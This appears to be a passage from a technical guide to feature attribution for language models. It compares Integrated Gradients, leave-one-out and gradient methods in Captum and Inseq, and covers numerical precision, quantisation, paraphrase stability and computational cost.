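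Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* claims that converting logits to probabilities doesn't affect attribution scores. Bastings and colleagues' results on BERT show that this is wrong for IG, and it is also wrong for language models in general.

Libraries also differ in how they merge token scores. According to Inseq's *aggregation functions*, the library gives a merged span the score of its strongest token. Interpreto, another library, reports scores for whole words by default, averages over each word's tokens, and uses logits as the target. Before treating two studies' "IG" results as coming from the same method, a reader needs to know the library, its version and all these settings for each study.

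### Numerical checks

The completeness gap measures how far IG's scores are from their correct total:

gap = sum of scores − [*f*(text) − *f*(baseline)]

Suppose the log-probability of an answer is −0.4 for the text and −9.4 for the baseline. The token scores should then add up to 9. If they add up to 8.1, the gap is −0.9, or 10 per cent of the total. Whether that matters depends on how close the ranked scores are. If the fifth and sixth tokens' scores differ by 0.05, an error of this size could easily change which one appears in the top five.

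By default, Captum uses 50 steps and doesn't report the gap. Its language-model tool seems unable to return the gap, but the developer can call the underlying IG function or compute the gap from the scores. Errors can cancel and leave a small gap, so the developer should also double the number of steps and check whether the top five tokens change.

The model's number format can also affect the scores. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 8 and 16, the values it can represent are 0.0625 apart, so a logit of 12.30 is rounded to 12.3125. Leave-one-out subtracts two such rounded logits, so a true effect of 0.03 may come out as 0 or 0.06. Converting the logits to 32-bit numbers afterwards doesn't restore the lost digits. The older float16 format is about eight times as precise but has a smaller range, so very small gradients can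 become zero. This is most likely when the target is the probability of an answer that is already nearly certain.

Quantisation reduces precision further by storing the model's weights in very few bits. The Captum tutorial loads Llama 2 with 4-bit weights to save memory and computes in bfloat16, without checking how this affects the scores. If the retailer deploys the 4-bit version, that is the right model to explain. Otherwise, the scores describe a slightly different model from the deployed one. Running about 30 prompts through both versions and comparing the five highest-scoring tokens would show whether the difference matters.

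Developers can also measure how much the target score moves when the text is unchanged. Captum's leave-one-out tool can process a response token by token or in a single pass, and according to its documentation, the logits may differ slightly between the two modes. If the log-probability of the same answer differs by 0.04, the developer should use one mode throughout and treat leave-one-out scores of about 0.04 as zero.

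### Stability under paraphrase

Small changes in wording shouldn't move an important cue far down the ranking if the model still relies on it to the same degree. To test this, the developer can write several versions of each validation prompt that keep the cue unchanged, for instance by replacing "I would like my money back" with "please refund me", and measure how often the cue stays among the top five.

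A paraphrase may also change the model's behaviour, in which case a faithful ranking should change too. The developer should therefore repeat the swap from 95 days to 12 in each version and compare only versions where the swap has a similar effect. Otherwise, the test would penalise methods for reflecting real changes in the model's behaviour.

Stability is only a secondary criterion, since ranking tokens by position alone gives almost the same order for every paraphrase of similar length. It is most useful for deciding between two methods with similar hit rates, or for estimating how far to trust a single heat map. If the cue drops out of the top five tokens in a third of paraphrases, reviewers should look at rankings for several versions of a request before drawing a conclusion.

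### When to use leave-one-out instead

All this work may cost more than running leave-one-out on every request. For 150 tokens, leave-one-out takes 151 forward passes. Suppose the comparison uses 200 prompts and covers leave-one-out, IG with 50 steps and two baselines, gradient norm and gradient × input. If forward and backward passes take equally long, each prompt needs

151 + 200 + 2 = 353 passes

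because gradient norm and gradient × input can share one forward and one backward pass. The total is 70,600. If gradient × input wins, it saves 149 passes on each real request, and the comparison pays for itself after about 470 requests. If IG with one baseline wins, it takes about 1,400.

These figures don't include the developer's time, which probably exceeds the computing time. On hardware that can handle 100 short passes a second, leave-one-out takes about four hours for 10,000 requests. Building and checking 200 validation prompts could take days. For a single study of short texts, the objection is therefore right, and the developer should use leave-one-out throughout.

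On longer prompts, the same method can score whole sentences first. A prompt of 1,000 tokens may have only 40 sentences, so scoring them takes 41 passes, one for the full prompt and one for each sentence. Scoring the tokens in the most important sentence then takes about 25 more.

Leave-one-out still needs a small test against random scores, because deleting text can leave an input that the model handles poorly. Miglani and colleagues recommend replacements that fit the context, such as another city in place of "Palm Coast". The scores then depend on the choice of city, so averaging over several cities is better.

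Leave-one-out also misses cues when any one of them is enough for the prediction. In an example from the Captum tutorial, a model predicts golf if a person is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast, so when both are true, removing one doesn't change the prediction. Shapley values can find such cues by removing details in combination. Three groups of details have only eight combinations, but 20 have about a million, so the developer has to test a sample.

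Gradient methods are more attractive when texts are long and numerous, or when a customer is waiting for the scores. They can also be combined with leave-one-out. For example, a gradient method can pick 20 tokens from a 1,000-token prompt, and leave-one-out can then score only those, which takes 22 passes instead of 1,001. The cue only has to be among those 20 for this to work, so the validation test should check for it in the top 20 instead of the top five.
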